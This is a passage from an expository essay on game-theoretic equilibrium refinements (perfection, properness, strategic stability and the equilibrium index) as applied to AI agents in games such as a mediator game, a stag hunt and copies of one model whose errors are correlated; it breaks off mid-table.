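Adding the option to wreck the system makes mutual defection a perfect equilibrium. It should not make mutual defection any more convincing, because wrecking never does better than defecting and usually does much worse. But delegating no longer weakly dominates defecting, because a delegator loses 4 points more than a defector when the partner wrecks the system. Suppose the partner intends to defect, delegates by mistake 1% of the time and wrecks the system by mistake 1% of the time. Delegating then earns 0.84 and defecting earns 0.86. Defecting still earns more however small the two equal probabilities become, which is enough to make mutual defection perfect.

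Myerson's remedy was to require that players make worse mistakes much less often. In an ε-proper equilibrium, each player uses every strategy with positive probability, and if strategy a gives a player a lower expected payoff than strategy b, the player uses a at most ε times as often as b. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε goes to zero. Every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

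Against a partner that nearly always defects, a player loses almost nothing by delegating by mistake but about 14 points by wrecking. So if it delegates by mistake with probability d, it can wreck with probability at most εd. Its partner gains 2d from delegating instead of defecting and loses at most 4εd, so delegating is better whenever ε is below one half. Mutual defection is therefore not proper, and mutual delegation is the only proper equilibrium.

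Properness also lets an assessor who has only the payoff table exclude some equilibria that depend on irrational later moves. Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table leads to a quasi-perfect outcome in every move-by-move game with that table.

Whether to require properness for AI agents depends on whether they make mistakes less often when those mistakes would lower their payoff more. In the game with wrecking, defecting remains the better choice if accidental wrecking is more than half as likely as accidental delegation. Training on a score discourages large losses more strongly than small ones, but only for errors that came up in training. The chance of an error from a faulty parser or a dropped connection doesn't depend on how much the resulting action will lower the payoff.

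### Which mistakes AI agents make

An equilibrium is perfect if it survives at least one pattern of vanishingly rare mistakes, but real agents may not follow that pattern. In the game with wrecking, mutual defection survives if the two possible mistakes are equally common, but not if wrecking is ten times rarer than the other mistake. When the agents are software, an assessor can often run them many times and count how often each unintended action occurs, which is more informative than knowing that some suitable pattern exists.

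The counts could even change the result for the mediator game. If unreadable replies counted as defections, as in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, and agents made no other mistakes, a partner that intended to defect would never delegate by accident. Then q would be zero, delegating and defecting would tie again, and mutual defection would no longer be ruled out. Selten's test excludes it only because the test assumes that every action, including delegation, can happen by mistake.

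Some apparent mistakes are also deliberate, such as GPT-4o's randomising in the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues. Only the frequency matters to a partner deciding what to do. If an agent occasionally delegates, for whatever reason, delegating becomes worthwhile for its partner. But an agent that randomises on purpose differs from Selten's players, who use inferior strategies no more often than they must, and its "mistakes" need not become rarer as its reliability improves.

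Perfection and properness also concern mistakes that become arbitrarily rare, so passing these tests doesn't show that an equilibrium would survive an error rate of 5%. If playing safe against a cooperator paid 8.9 instead of 7 in the stag hunt, mutual cooperation would still be strict, and therefore both perfect and proper. But with a partner that errs 5% of the time, cooperating would earn 8.55 and playing safe about 8.86. A later section calculates how much error an equilibrium can tolerate.

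### Copies that err together

The assumption that players err independently is doubtful when they are copies of one model. Even different models tend to fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that process images and text had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

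These results concern answers to questions, some of which are hard for every model, so they are only indirect evidence about slips in games. Copies of the same model have more in common than different models do, but each copy usually samples its output separately, and random sampling could cause one copy to slip and not the other. A misleading sentence in a shared prompt, or a bug in a shared tool, is more likely to affect both.

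The argument against mutual defection in the mediator game can fail when mistakes are shared. Suppose two copies intend to defect, and a fault occasionally makes both delegate, but never just one. Whenever a copy defects as intended, its partner also defects, so the copy would gain nothing by delegating alone.

With three players, correlation between mistakes can change whether an equilibrium passes the test. Suppose an agent needs a file from at least one of two copies, and each copy intends to deliver because it is rewarded for doing so. The agent can rely on the copies to back each other up, or it can book a fallback service that starts automatically if either copy fails and then reduces the agent's payoff by 1 point.

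| | Both deliver | One fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rely on the copies** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Book the fallback** | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If each copy fails independently 1% of the time, exactly one fails in 1.98% of cases and both fail in 0.01%. Compared with booking the fallback, relying on the copies gains 1 point in the first case and loses 4 in the second, so it is better by about 0.019 on average. It remains better as independent failures become rarer, because double failures become rare much faster than single ones. Booking the fallback is therefore not part of any perfect equilibrium, although no other strategy weakly dominates it. If the copies instead always fail together, still 1% of the time, the fallback is better by 0.04 on average.

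Whether to rely on the copies or use the fallback depends on r, the probability that one copy has failed given that the other has. If each copy fails with probability ε, exactly one fails with probability 2ε(1 − r) and both fail with probability εr. Relying on the copies is better if 2(1 − r) > 4r, which means r < 1/3. Because ε cancels out, making the copies more reliable does not remove the need for the fallback unless it also makes their failures less correlated. Selten's test can therefore reject a sensible precaution against a common fault.

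Some refinements allow for correlated mistakes. In Myerson's 1986 version, several players can err together, but mistakes by a larger group must be infinitely rarer than those by a smaller one. That would still exclude the fallback. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Huang, Kline and Man, 2025) drops this ordering. In its model, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and sometimes makes mistakes. Because the mistakes have a common source, a double error can be more likely than a single one, so relying on the copies and booking the fallback would both pass.

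Huang and colleagues also prove that their refinement never permits a weakly dominated strategy, so it still excludes mutual defection in the mediator game. This is consistent with the example of the two copies that always slip together, because the refinement gives every combination of actions some positive probability, including one player delegating while the other defects.

To choose between the two plans for the file, an assessor would need to estimate r, and could adapt the method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The paper has each model answer every question five times, counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, and compares that count with the number predicted from other models' errors. For copies in a game, the assessor could repeat the same situations with shared prompts and tools and count how often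 both copies fail at once.

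## Changed payoffs and redescribed games: strategic stability

An equilibrium can be trembling-hand perfect because of a single pattern of mistakes, and whether it passes this test can depend on strategies that no sensible player would use. In the mediator game, mutual defection became perfect once the payoff table included an option to wreck the system. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, looked for a test without these weaknesses. They started from the properties that a self-enforcing solution should have, then searched for a definition that satisfied them.

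| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Existence | Every finite game has a solution |
| Admissibility | No player uses a weakly dominated strategy |
| Backward induction | Players expect rational play from any point onwards, including points they did not expect to reach |
| Iterated dominance | The solution still holds after the deletion of a dominated strategy |
| Forward induction | Players who see an unexpected move look for a rational reason behind it |
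| Invariance | Adding a strategy that only copies a mixture of existing ones makes no difference |

Trembling-hand perfection violates iterated dominance in the game with wrecking. Defecting weakly dominates wrecking, and deleting wrecking leaves the two-strategy mediator game, in which only mutual delegation is perfect. If a solution concept must satisfy iterated dominance, mutual defection therefore cannot be a solution of the larger game by itself.

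### Forward induction

Suppose that before the stag hunt, the first agent can choose to work alone, which earns it 8.5 and leaves its partner with 8. If it joins instead, the partner sees this but not what the first agent will do next.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Work alone** | 8.5, 8 | 8.5, 8 |
| **Join and cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Join and play safe** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

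Backward induction allows the first agent to work alone for 8.5, because joining would earn it only 8 if both agents would play safe in the stag hunt. Forward induction excludes this outcome. An agent that joins and then plays safe earns at most 8, so it would have done better alone. A partner that sees the first agent join should conclude that it intends to cooperate, and should cooperate too. The first agent can predict this, so it joins and both earn 9. Unlike making a promise, joining means giving up 8.5, so the partner can infer something about the first agent's plans from it.

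This argument assumes that the first agent joined on purpose. The partner does better to play safe if more than one in five of the agents that join then play safe, and a scheduling bug that enrols agents by accident could produce that many. The argument also assumes that the partner is confident about the first agent's payoffs. Hillas and Kohlberg describe work by Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine and by Reny on the case where an unexpected move can mean that a player's payoffs differ from those in the description. In that case, every perfect equilibrium of the payoff table is self-enforcing, including the one in which the first agent works alone and the partner would play safe. This objection seems especially serious for AI agents, because an assessor may know their goals only roughly.

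Van Damme wanted a stronger form of forward induction. Suppose a player can either take an outside option or enter a game in which exactly one equilibrium would earn it more than that option. Van Damme considers the only plausible outcome to be that the player enters and both players play this equilibrium. Stability does not guarantee this. In van Damme's example, the player can stay out because it is unsure which of two actions its opponent would choose. Hillas and Kohlberg defend that outcome as self-enforcing, because an opponent that sees the player enter may be just as unsure what the player intends to do next.

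### Listing the same options differently

An agent that can randomise can already play any mixture of its listed strategies, so adding one of those mixtures to the payoff table as a separate row does not change the agent's incentives. Invariance requires that the solution not change either, and some of the earlier refinements fail this requirement.

Suppose an assessor adds a "trial" option to the joining game. Under this option, the first agent works alone 95% of the time and otherwise joins and cooperates. The trial earns the first agent 8.525 if the partner cooperates and 8.075 if the partner plays safe. When the first agent chooses the trial, the partner earns 8.05 by cooperating and 7.95 by playing safe.

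Without the trial, the first agent working alone and the partner playing safe is a proper equilibrium. Against a safe partner, joining and playing safe lowers the first agent's payoff by 0.5 compared with working alone, while joining and cooperating lowers it by 8.5. Properness requires the mistake with the larger loss to be much rarer, so an agent that joins by mistake will probably play safe, and the partner should too.

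Once the trial is added to the table as a redundant row, it becomes the agent's least harmful mistake, lowering the agent's payoff by 0.425. Joining and playing safe must now be much rarer than the trial, and an agent that joins through a trial always cooperates. The partner therefore does better to cooperate, and working alone is no longer proper.

The same row also affects perfection when trembles occur at each move. Suppose the first agent decides whether to work alone and, if not, chooses among its other options. Without the trial, working alone is perfect, because the agents could expect each other to play safe later. If the trial is available at the second step, it strictly dominates joining and playing safe, earning 8.525 or 8.075 where playing safe earns 7 or 8. The partner should then cooperate, and the first agent should join.

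Hillas and Kohlberg use the same construction in a different game. In every example they examined, backward induction and invariance together gave the results of forward induction. Someone who accepts the first two principles may therefore have to accept the third too. Perfection with one tremble per plan satisfies invariance, but adding a dominated strategy can still change its result, as in the wrecking example.

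Invariance matters for AI agents because there is no fixed list of their options. Assessors might differ on whether to treat an occasional exploratory move as a separate strategy or as part of a mixed strategy, and whether to list a purchase as a single action or as a search, a quote and a payment. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, compare invariance to the absence of framing effects, which occur when people respond differently to the same information depending on how it is presented.

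Invariance concerns incentives, though, and Hillas and Kohlberg do not claim that presentation has no effect on the strategies people actually play. Dividing a purchase into three tool calls may give an agent three chances to make an error. Hillas and Kohlberg include any real error probabilities in the description of the game. Two descriptions with different error rates are then different games, and invariance does not require them to have the same solution.

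### Why the solution has to be a set

Kohlberg and Mertens used a small game to show that no single equilibrium can meet all their requirements.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player earns at least 2 from top and at most 1 from anything else, so it always plays top. The column player then gets 2 from either column, so top combined with any mixture of left and right is an equilibrium.

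Middle and bottom are both strictly dominated, so the solution should still hold if either is removed. Without bottom, left weakly dominates right, and admissibility leaves only top-left. Without middle, right weakly dominates left, and admissibility leaves only top-right. No single equilibrium can be both top-left and top-right, so the solution must be a set that contains both.

The row player could be an agent that normally finishes a job itself, and the column player a partner that keeps one of two recovery plans ready, each suited to a different failure. The better plan depends on which failure is more likely, and the payoffs contain no information about that.

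Backward induction and invariance also conflict if the solution has to be a single equilibrium. In another of Kohlberg and Mertens's games, the first player can take 1 from the second for certain or start a guessing game in which the winner takes 2 from the loser. Backward induction requires the second player to choose left half the time in the guessing game. If the first player also has a redundant option that takes the certain 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise bets on left, the second player must choose left one third of the time instead. Changing the probabilities in the redundant option changes this fraction again, although the underlying incentives stay the same. In all these versions the first player takes the certain 1, so the second player never gets to choose.

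Hillas and Kohlberg suggest that such a set describes one pattern of behaviour and leaves open details that the players do not need to settle. They admit that they do not fully understand this, especially with more than two players. Sets with more than one equilibrium are also less common than these examples might suggest, since Kohlberg and Mertens proved that their sets shrink to single equilibria in generic games, whose payoffs have no special coincidences such as exact ties. But payoff tables for games with several moves often have ties, because plans that differ only at unreached points lead to the same result.

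### Hyperstable, fully stable and stable sets

*Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2006) summarises three kinds of set that Kohlberg and Mertens defined. For each kind, every slightly perturbed game must have an equilibrium near the set. The set must also be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary points, and minimal, meaning that no smaller closed set meets this requirement. These conditions must still hold when redundant strategies are added.

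| Kind of set | What it must survive | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperstable | Every small change in payoffs | Can include weakly dominated strategies |
| Fully stable | Every slight restriction of the players' mixed strategies to a flat-sided region that gives each action positive probability | Can include weakly dominated strategies |
| Stable | Every small tremble | Can conflict with backward induction |

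For a stable set, a tremble replaces each pure strategy s of player n with the mixture (1 − δₙ)s + δₙηₙ. Here δₙ is the small probability of a mistake, and ηₙ gives the probability of each action when a mistake happens, whatever the player intended. The restrictions for a fully stable set are more general, because these probabilities can depend on the intended action.

In the mediator game, each player earns 1, plus another 2 if both delegate. Suppose δ is 0.02 for both players, and a mistake is equally likely to produce either action. An agent that intends to delegate then does so 99% of the time, and one that intends to defect delegates 1% of the time. The expected payoffs for each pair of intentions are:

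| | Intend to delegate | Intend to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Intend to delegate** | 2.9602, 2.9602 | 1.0198, 1.0198 |
| **Intend to defect** | 1.0198, 1.0198 | 1.0002, 1.0002 |

The trembles have the same effect as a small change in the payoffs, and they make delegating strictly better. But trembles cannot reproduce every small payoff change. In the three-by-two game without its bottom row, trembles by the row player always make left better for the column player, so the only stable set is top-left. If an operator adds 0.01 to the column player's payoff at top-right, the only equilibrium is top-right. A hyperstable set must therefore include top-right, even though right is weakly dominated in the original game.

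An assessor worried about mistakes can use stability, but one who expects operators to adjust payoffs arbitrarily needs hyperstability. Hyperstability is hard to check directly because it covers every equivalent version of the game as well as every small payoff change. Pahl and Pimienta (2024) proved in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* that, for generic two-player games with several moves, an equilibrium component is hyperstable exactly when its index, the subject of the next section, is not zero.

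### Mertens's repair

Kohlberg and Mertens saw their definition of stability as a first attempt, and Hillas and Kohlberg describe two defects in it. In an example by Faruk Gul, a game with only one subgame-perfect equilibrium has a stable set that leads to a different outcome. Stable sets are also often disconnected, so a single solution can combine separate patterns of behaviour.

The three-by-two game has a disconnected stable set. The column player does better with left if the row player plays middle by mistake more often than bottom, and with right if bottom is the more common mistake. So for every pattern of mistakes, there is an equilibrium near top-left or top-right. Because the 1986 definition requires a minimal set, the stable set contains only these two equilibria and none of the mixtures that connect them.

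Mertens's repair uses the idea of an essential covering. A single strip of cloth that covers a plank and is pinned at both ends is essential, because nobody can slide it off the middle without tearing it. Two shorter strips that overlap in the middle also cover the plank, but this covering is not essential, because each strip is pinned only at its outer end and someone could pull both back to leave the middle bare.

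In the three-by-two game, the plank represents the possible patterns of mistakes, from all middle to all bottom, and the cloth represents the equilibria of the perturbed games. The equilibria near top-left form one short strip and those near top-right form the other. When the two mistakes are equally common, every mixture of left and right is also an equilibrium, and these mixtures join the two strips. Mertens dropped the requirement that the set be minimal and required instead that it come from a connected, essential piece of this covering. His stable set is therefore the whole line from top-left to top-right.

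This change also restores backward induction, as Govindan and Wilson explain. The 1986 definition guarantees a nearby equilibrium for any pattern of mistakes fixed in advance. In a proper equilibrium, the pattern depends on the equilibrium itself, because mistakes that lower a player's payoff more must be rarer. The analyst therefore has to find an equilibrium and a pattern of mistakes that fit each other. An essential covering guarantees that such a pair exists, while a covering made of separate pieces does not. Every stable set in Mertens's sense thus contains a proper equilibrium, and so includes sensible play after unexpected moves.

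The full definition uses cohomology, a tool from algebraic topology. Roughly, each equilibrium of a perturbed game counts as +1 or −1, and the total must be the same nonzero number for almost all small perturbations.

Mertens's version would also make a large system of agents easier to assess. If outsiders' actions do not affect a group's payoffs, an assessor can analyse the group alone and get the same solutions. If separate groups play unrelated games, the assessor can analyse each game separately. For example, on a platform with thousands of agents, two that share a private computing budget need only a two-player analysis if no other agent affects their payoffs.

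### From definitions to axioms

Mertens's definition would be easier to trust if it followed from simple principles. Kohlberg and Mertens did not feel ready to work from axioms, but Govindan and Wilson have since done so in stages. In 2006 they proved that any refinement satisfying two principles selects only sets that are stable in the 1986 sense, except that the sets need not be minimal. The first principle is invariance. The second is a strong form of backward induction, which requires every small pattern of trembles to pick out a quasi-perfect equilibrium within the chosen set.

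The strong form of backward induction mentions trembles, so it assumes part of what a sceptic might question. The 2025 paper needs only the ordinary form, in which each solution contains at least one quasi-perfect equilibrium. It combines this with two invariance axioms. Solutions should not change when the analyst adds dominated strategies that are irrelevant to the original players' decisions, or adds players who are irrelevant in the same sense. The first axiom applies only if the larger game has the same equilibria and each player's preferences among the original strategies stay the same for corresponding beliefs about the others, including beliefs about slightly unexpected play.

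Govindan and Wilson proved that Mertens's stability satisfies all three axioms. In generic games with any finite number of players, every solution chosen by another concept that satisfies the axioms contains a stable set. Each solution in these games leads to a single outcome, so the axioms allow only stable outcomes. They had proved a similar axiomatic result after the 2006 theorem, but only for two-player games.

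Stronger versions of the two invariance axioms lead to sets with a nonzero index instead of stable sets. Govindan and Wilson prefer stability, mainly because sets with a nonzero index can include weakly dominated strategies. The choice seems less clear for AI systems, where payoffs can change in ways that no pattern of mistakes would reproduce.

Checking stability in full requires mapping the equilibria of all the perturbed games, which Govindan and Wilson call "a forbidding task". As shortcuts, they recommend deleting dominated strategies repeatedly, applying forward induction, restricting attention to connected sets of undominated equilibria, and trying perturbations that suit the application. For AI agents, the observed kinds of error would be natural perturbations to try.

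### The mediator game and the stag hunt

The mediator game has exact ties, so the 2025 theorem does not cover it, but its stable set is easy to find. Delegating is the better choice under every tremble, so mutual delegation is the only stable set. This remains true if the agents can also wreck the system, because mutual defection then survives only some trembles, and a stable set must survive them all. Stability gives the same result as properness without assuming that agents make worse mistakes less often.

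In the joining game, the only stable set has the first agent join and both agents cooperate. But this holds only for arbitrarily small disturbances. If the partner intends to cooperate but plays safe by mistake 6% of the time, joining and cooperating earns the first agent 0.94 × 9 = 8.46, which is less than the 8.5 from working alone. Cooperation therefore breaks down at an error rate that many software systems could reach.

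A stability analysis also assumes a fixed set of players and options. Govindan and Wilson describe a game in which two players can each take an outside option in turn, and play a small game if neither does. It has two equilibrium outcomes, with payoffs of (3, 6) and (4, 3). Repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only the first. If the first player has one more action in the small game, the same two outcomes remain possible, but repeated deletion leaves only the second. The extra action is not redundant, so invariance does not apply. If a new model version can do something its predecessor could not, the assessor has to repeat the analysis, even if no agent is likely to use the new ability.

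Mistakes must also be independent across players, as they were in Selten's test. Hillas and Kohlberg say they are less confident about this assumption than about invariance. The example of the agent that relies on two copies for a file showed why independence is doubtful for copies of one model.

In the original stag hunt, without the outside option, stability excludes none of the equilibria. Mutual cooperation and mutual safety are both strict, so each is a stable set by itself. The mixed equilibrium is also a stable set, because small disturbances shift it without eliminating it. For example, if playing safe against a cooperator paid 7.1 instead of 7, each player would cooperate with probability 0.808 instead of 0.8 in the mixed equilibrium. This does not establish whether learning agents would stay at such an equilibrium, which the section on further training discusses.

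Mutual safety is strategically stable even though both agents would prefer mutual cooperation, because stability depends only on which replies are best. Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate this by subtracting 7 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates, which leaves the best replies unchanged.

| | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Play safe** | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

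The amount subtracted from a player's payoff depends only on what the other player does, so it does not affect either player's choice. Cooperating is still better exactly when the partner cooperates with probability above 4/5. But each player now gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 8 from mutual safety, so both would prefer the outcome they previously wanted to avoid. Stability gives the same result for both tables, so it cannot select an equilibrium based on which one is better for everyone.

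## The index of an equilibrium

The index is a whole number assigned to each equilibrium or component of equilibria, and it replaces much of the work of checking strategic stability. Topologists developed the theory behind it to count the fixed points of a map, the points that the map does not move. Nash equilibria are the fixed points of suitable maps, so the theory also applies to games.

### Calculating the index

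In the stag hunt, let p be the probability that the first agent cooperates and q the probability that the second does. The first agent earns 9q by cooperating and 7q + 8(1 − q) by playing safe, so cooperating is better by 10q − 8. For the second agent, cooperating is better by 10p − 8. Now suppose each agent shifts its probability of cooperating by 1% of this advantage:

p′ = p + 0.01(10q − 8)

q′ = q + 0.01(10p − 8)

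A probability that would go above 1 or below 0 stops at that limit. The only fixed points of this map are the game's three Nash equilibria.

The displacement (p − p′, q − q′) is therefore zero at an equilibrium and nowhere else. The rates at which each part of the displacement changes with p and with q form a matrix. The index is +1 if the determinant of this matrix is positive and −1 if it is negative.

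- Near the mixed equilibrium, the displacement is (0.08 − 0.1q, 0.08 − 0.1p). The matrix has rows (0, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0), so its determinant is 0 × 0 − (−0.1) × (−0.1) = −0.01. The index is −1.
- Near mutual cooperation, the map pushes both probabilities up to 1, where they stop. The displacement is (p − 1, q − 1), the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the determinant is 1. The index is +1.
- Near mutual safety, the map pushes both probabilities down to 0, the displacement is (p, q), and the index is again +1.

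*On Sustainable Equilibria* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2020) reports that under mild conditions the index depends only on the game, so another map with the same fixed points would give the same signs.

The mixed equilibrium has a negative index because each agent's cooperation makes cooperation more attractive to the other. Some other mixed equilibria have an index of +1. Suppose one agent is tempted to cut corners when nobody checks its work, and its partner wants to check only when the agent cuts corners. The two nonzero entries in the matrix then have opposite signs, so the determinant is positive.

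The indices of the three equilibria in the stag hunt add up to +1, as the indices of the equilibria do in every game. *The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) illustrates this with a smooth curve that maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself. The curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it must cross downwards one more time than it crosses upwards. Each downward crossing is a fixed point with index +1, and each upward crossing is a fixed point with index −1.

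Every strict equilibrium has index +1, so a game with two of them must have other equilibria that bring the total back to +1. McLennan cites a result by Gul, Pearce and Stacchetti that a generic game with n pure equilibria has at least n − 1 mixed ones. An assessor who finds three strict conventions among a group of agents can therefore usually expect at least two mixed equilibria.

The determinant test does not work for mutual defection in the mediator game. The test requires a regular equilibrium, where every unused strategy does strictly worse than the ones in use. Mutual defection is not regular, because a player that delegates alone gets 1, the same as a player that defects. The assessor can instead use the sum of the indices over all equilibria, which is +1. Mutual delegation is strict and so has index +1, so mutual defection has index 0.

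McLennan proves that strategies that are not best replies at an equilibrium do not affect its index. Mutual defection became trembling-hand perfect when the option to wreck the system was added, but neither adding that option nor putting direct cooperation back into the mediator game changes the index.

### A fee for delegating

*Polytope-form games and index/degree theories for extensive-form games* (Pahl, 2023) describes another way to calculate the index when payoffs are tied, which is to change the payoffs slightly so that all the equilibria become regular, then add up the indices of those near the original equilibrium or component. The total is the same for every sufficiently small change of this kind.

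Suppose the mediator charges each player that delegates a fee c. If the partner delegates with probability q, delegating now pays 2q − c more than defecting. With a fee of 0.1, a player that delegates alone gets 0.9 instead of 1, so mutual defection becomes a strict equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium also appears, in which each player delegates with probability c/2, or 5%. If the mediator instead pays a small subsidy, delegating is better whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

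| Fee | Mutual delegation | Mutual defection | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy (c below 0) | +1 | Not an equilibrium | None |
| No fee | +1 | 0 | None |
| Between 0 and 2 | +1 | +1 | −1, delegating with probability c/2 |
| Exactly 2 | 0 | +1 | None |
| Above 2 | Not an equilibrium | +1 | None |

When delegating is free, mutual defection has index 0. With a small fee for delegating, there are two equilibria near mutual defection, and their indices, +1 and −1, also sum to 0. The sum is 0 with a subsidy too, because there are then no equilibria near mutual defection.

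An index of 0 therefore means that the result may depend on an exact tie. In the mediator game, a tiny change in the mediator's fee can remove mutual defection as an equilibrium or make it a strict one. The earlier tests rejected mutual defection, but with a fee of a hundredth of a point it would pass all the tests based on mistakes and small payoff changes. Running a mediator costs something, so the version with a fee is probably more realistic. An assessor who modelled delegation as free would wrongly rule out mutual defection, which is a strict equilibrium when there is a fee.

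The cooperative equilibrium can also have an index of 0. At a fee of 2, players that delegate together get 1 each, no more than they would get by defecting, and any increase in the fee removes the equilibrium. At a fee of 1.99 its index is still +1, although an increase of just over 0.01 would remove it, so the index does not measure how large a change it takes to remove an equilibrium.

### What a nonzero index guarantees

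If a component has a nonzero index, the game still has an equilibrium near it after any slight change in payoffs, or if the players make rare mistakes. McLennan notes that such a component must therefore contain a strategically stable set in the 1986 sense.

The guarantee also covers equilibria with negative indices, so small disturbances can shift the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt but not remove it. Because this equilibrium marks how confident an agent must be in its partner before cooperating is worthwhile, small adjustments to the payoffs will not eliminate the need for trust.

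The guarantee extends from a simple description of a game to a more detailed one, which is useful when the players are AI agents. An assessor might describe a negotiation with two strategies per agent when the real agents have thousands. McLennan considers a detailed game in which each strategy corresponds to one in the simple game, and the payoffs differ from those of the simple game by less than some small amount. If that amount is small enough, the detailed equilibria that correspond to a given simple equilibrium have the same total index as it does. A nonzero index in the simple game therefore guarantees that the detailed game has a matching equilibrium, while an index of 0 does not. It is hard to show that the payoffs are close enough, because one overlooked strategy with a large payoff is enough to break the correspondence.

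The number of complete plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game tree, which is a practical problem for long interactions. Pahl proves that merging plans that are equivalent for every player doesn't change the index, and gives formulas that don't require the full payoff table.

The index also nearly characterises hyperstability, the version of stability that covers arbitrary small payoff changes. Govindan and Wilson proved that a component of any finite game has a nonzero index exactly when it is uniformly hyperstable. "Uniformly" means that a single limit on the size of payoff changes works for all equivalent versions of the game. Pahl and Pimienta's theorem from the previous section removes the uniformity condition for generic two-player games with several moves. In those games, if a component has index 0, some arbitrarily small payoff change, possibly in a version with redundant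 strategies, leaves no equilibrium near the component.

### Which equilibria can attract agents that adjust

A nonzero index guarantees that there will be an equilibrium nearby, but not that agents will return to it after a disturbance. Demichelis and Ritzberger (2000), in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, showed how the index bears on whether they return. They considered a broad class of processes in which no player's strategy ever moves in a direction that lowers that player's expected payoff, given the others' current strategies. A component is asymptotically stable under such a process if play that starts close to it stays close and eventually converges to it. They proved that a component can be asymptotically stable under such a process only if its index equals its Euler characteristic.

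The Euler characteristic of a shape made of points, edges and triangles is the number of points, minus the number of edges, plus the number of triangles. A single point has an Euler characteristic of 1, and so does a line segment, which has two points and one edge. The outline of a triangle has three points and three edges, which gives 0, and any other closed loop also has 0. The surface of a triangular pyramid has 4 − 6 + 4 = 2.

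The index of a stable component must equal its Euler characteristic because the component attracts all nearby points. If the process runs long enough, it squeezes a whole neighbourhood onto the component. The index does not change during this squeezing, and at the end it equals the index of a map that leaves every point of the component where it is. Topologists define the Euler characteristic in general as the index of such a map.

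An isolated equilibrium is a single point, so it can be stable only if its index is +1. This rules out the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt. Each agent does better by cooperating more if both cooperate with a probability slightly above 0.8, and by cooperating less if that probability is slightly below 0.8. In the mediator game with a fee of 0.1, the mixed equilibrium at 5% is unstable in a similar way. Without a fee, mutual defection cannot be stable either, because its index is 0.

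Some games have no component that passes. McLennan describes one by Kohlberg and Mertens in which all the equilibria form a single closed loop, with an index of +1 and an Euler characteristic of 0. No process in the class can make play settle there. However, slight changes to the payoffs create strict equilibria, which are stable.

Components with an index of 0 can also be stable if they have the right shape. Suppose three copies of a model each choose one of two cloud providers, and their shared job fails only if all three choose the same one. Each copy gets a payoff of 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails. Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen call such games minimal diversity games, and McLennan uses them to contrast strategic stability with stability under adjustment.

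In one equilibrium, each of the three copies picks a provider by tossing a coin, and the job fails a quarter of the time. In all the others, one copy definitely uses the first provider, another definitely uses the second, and the third can do anything. There are six ways to assign the copies to providers without giving all three the same one. Changing the third copy's choice leads from one of these assignments to the next, so the six assignments and the mixtures between them form a closed loop. The loop has six vertices and six edges, so its Euler characteristic is 6 − 6 = 0.

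Near the loop, copies that adjust towards higher payoffs make failure less likely, so the loop is stable. The theorem then implies that the loop has index 0, which leaves +1 for tossing coins. Yet tossing coins is unstable, because once two copies lean towards different providers, each has reason to lean further. An assessor who preferred +1 to 0 would therefore choose tossing coins, which fails a quarter of the time, over the equilibria in the loop, which never fail.

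The index of 0 still matters, because it means the loop's equilibria may not survive a small change in payoffs. Suppose each copy gets an extra 0.01 for using the same provider as the next copy in a fixed circular order, perhaps because transferring data is cheaper. In each of the six assignments, exactly one copy now gains by switching, and its switch gives another copy a reason to switch. The only equilibrium left is the one with coin tosses. If the bonus is small enough, copies that adjust gradually from a successful assignment will still stay close to the loop and keep moving around it. The job would almost always succeed, but no assignment would last, which is a problem only if the operator needs each copy to keep the same provider.

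Demichelis and Ritzberger found that whenever a stable component has an Euler characteristic of 0, a slight change to the process can remove all its resting points near the component. If the Euler characteristic is not 0, the stable component contains a strategically stable set. Agents that only drift towards higher payoffs can therefore end up near equilibria that pass tests designed for perfectly rational players. The section on further training discusses whether real training resembles these processes.

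### Sustainable equilibria and the index +1 principle

Myerson (1996), in *Sustainable equilibria in culturally familiar games*, linked the index to social norms. When people play a game, others in their society have usually played it before, and that history shapes what everyone expects. An equilibrium is sustainable if it could become the norm in some society. When two people want to meet but prefer different places, meeting at either place could be the norm, but randomising between them could not. Myerson conjectured that the index determines which equilibria are sustainable.

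Josef Hofbauer later defined this precisely. An equilibrium is sustainable if adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it can make it the game's only equilibrium. Bernhard von Stengel and Arndt von Schemde proved for two players that a regular equilibrium is sustainable exactly when its index is +1, and Govindan and colleagues extended the proof to any finite number of players.

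Adding one option to the stag hunt can make mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. The table lists a player's own payoffs, and both players have the same options.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe | Partner uses extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| **Play safe** | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| **Use extra option** | 8 | 9 | 1 |

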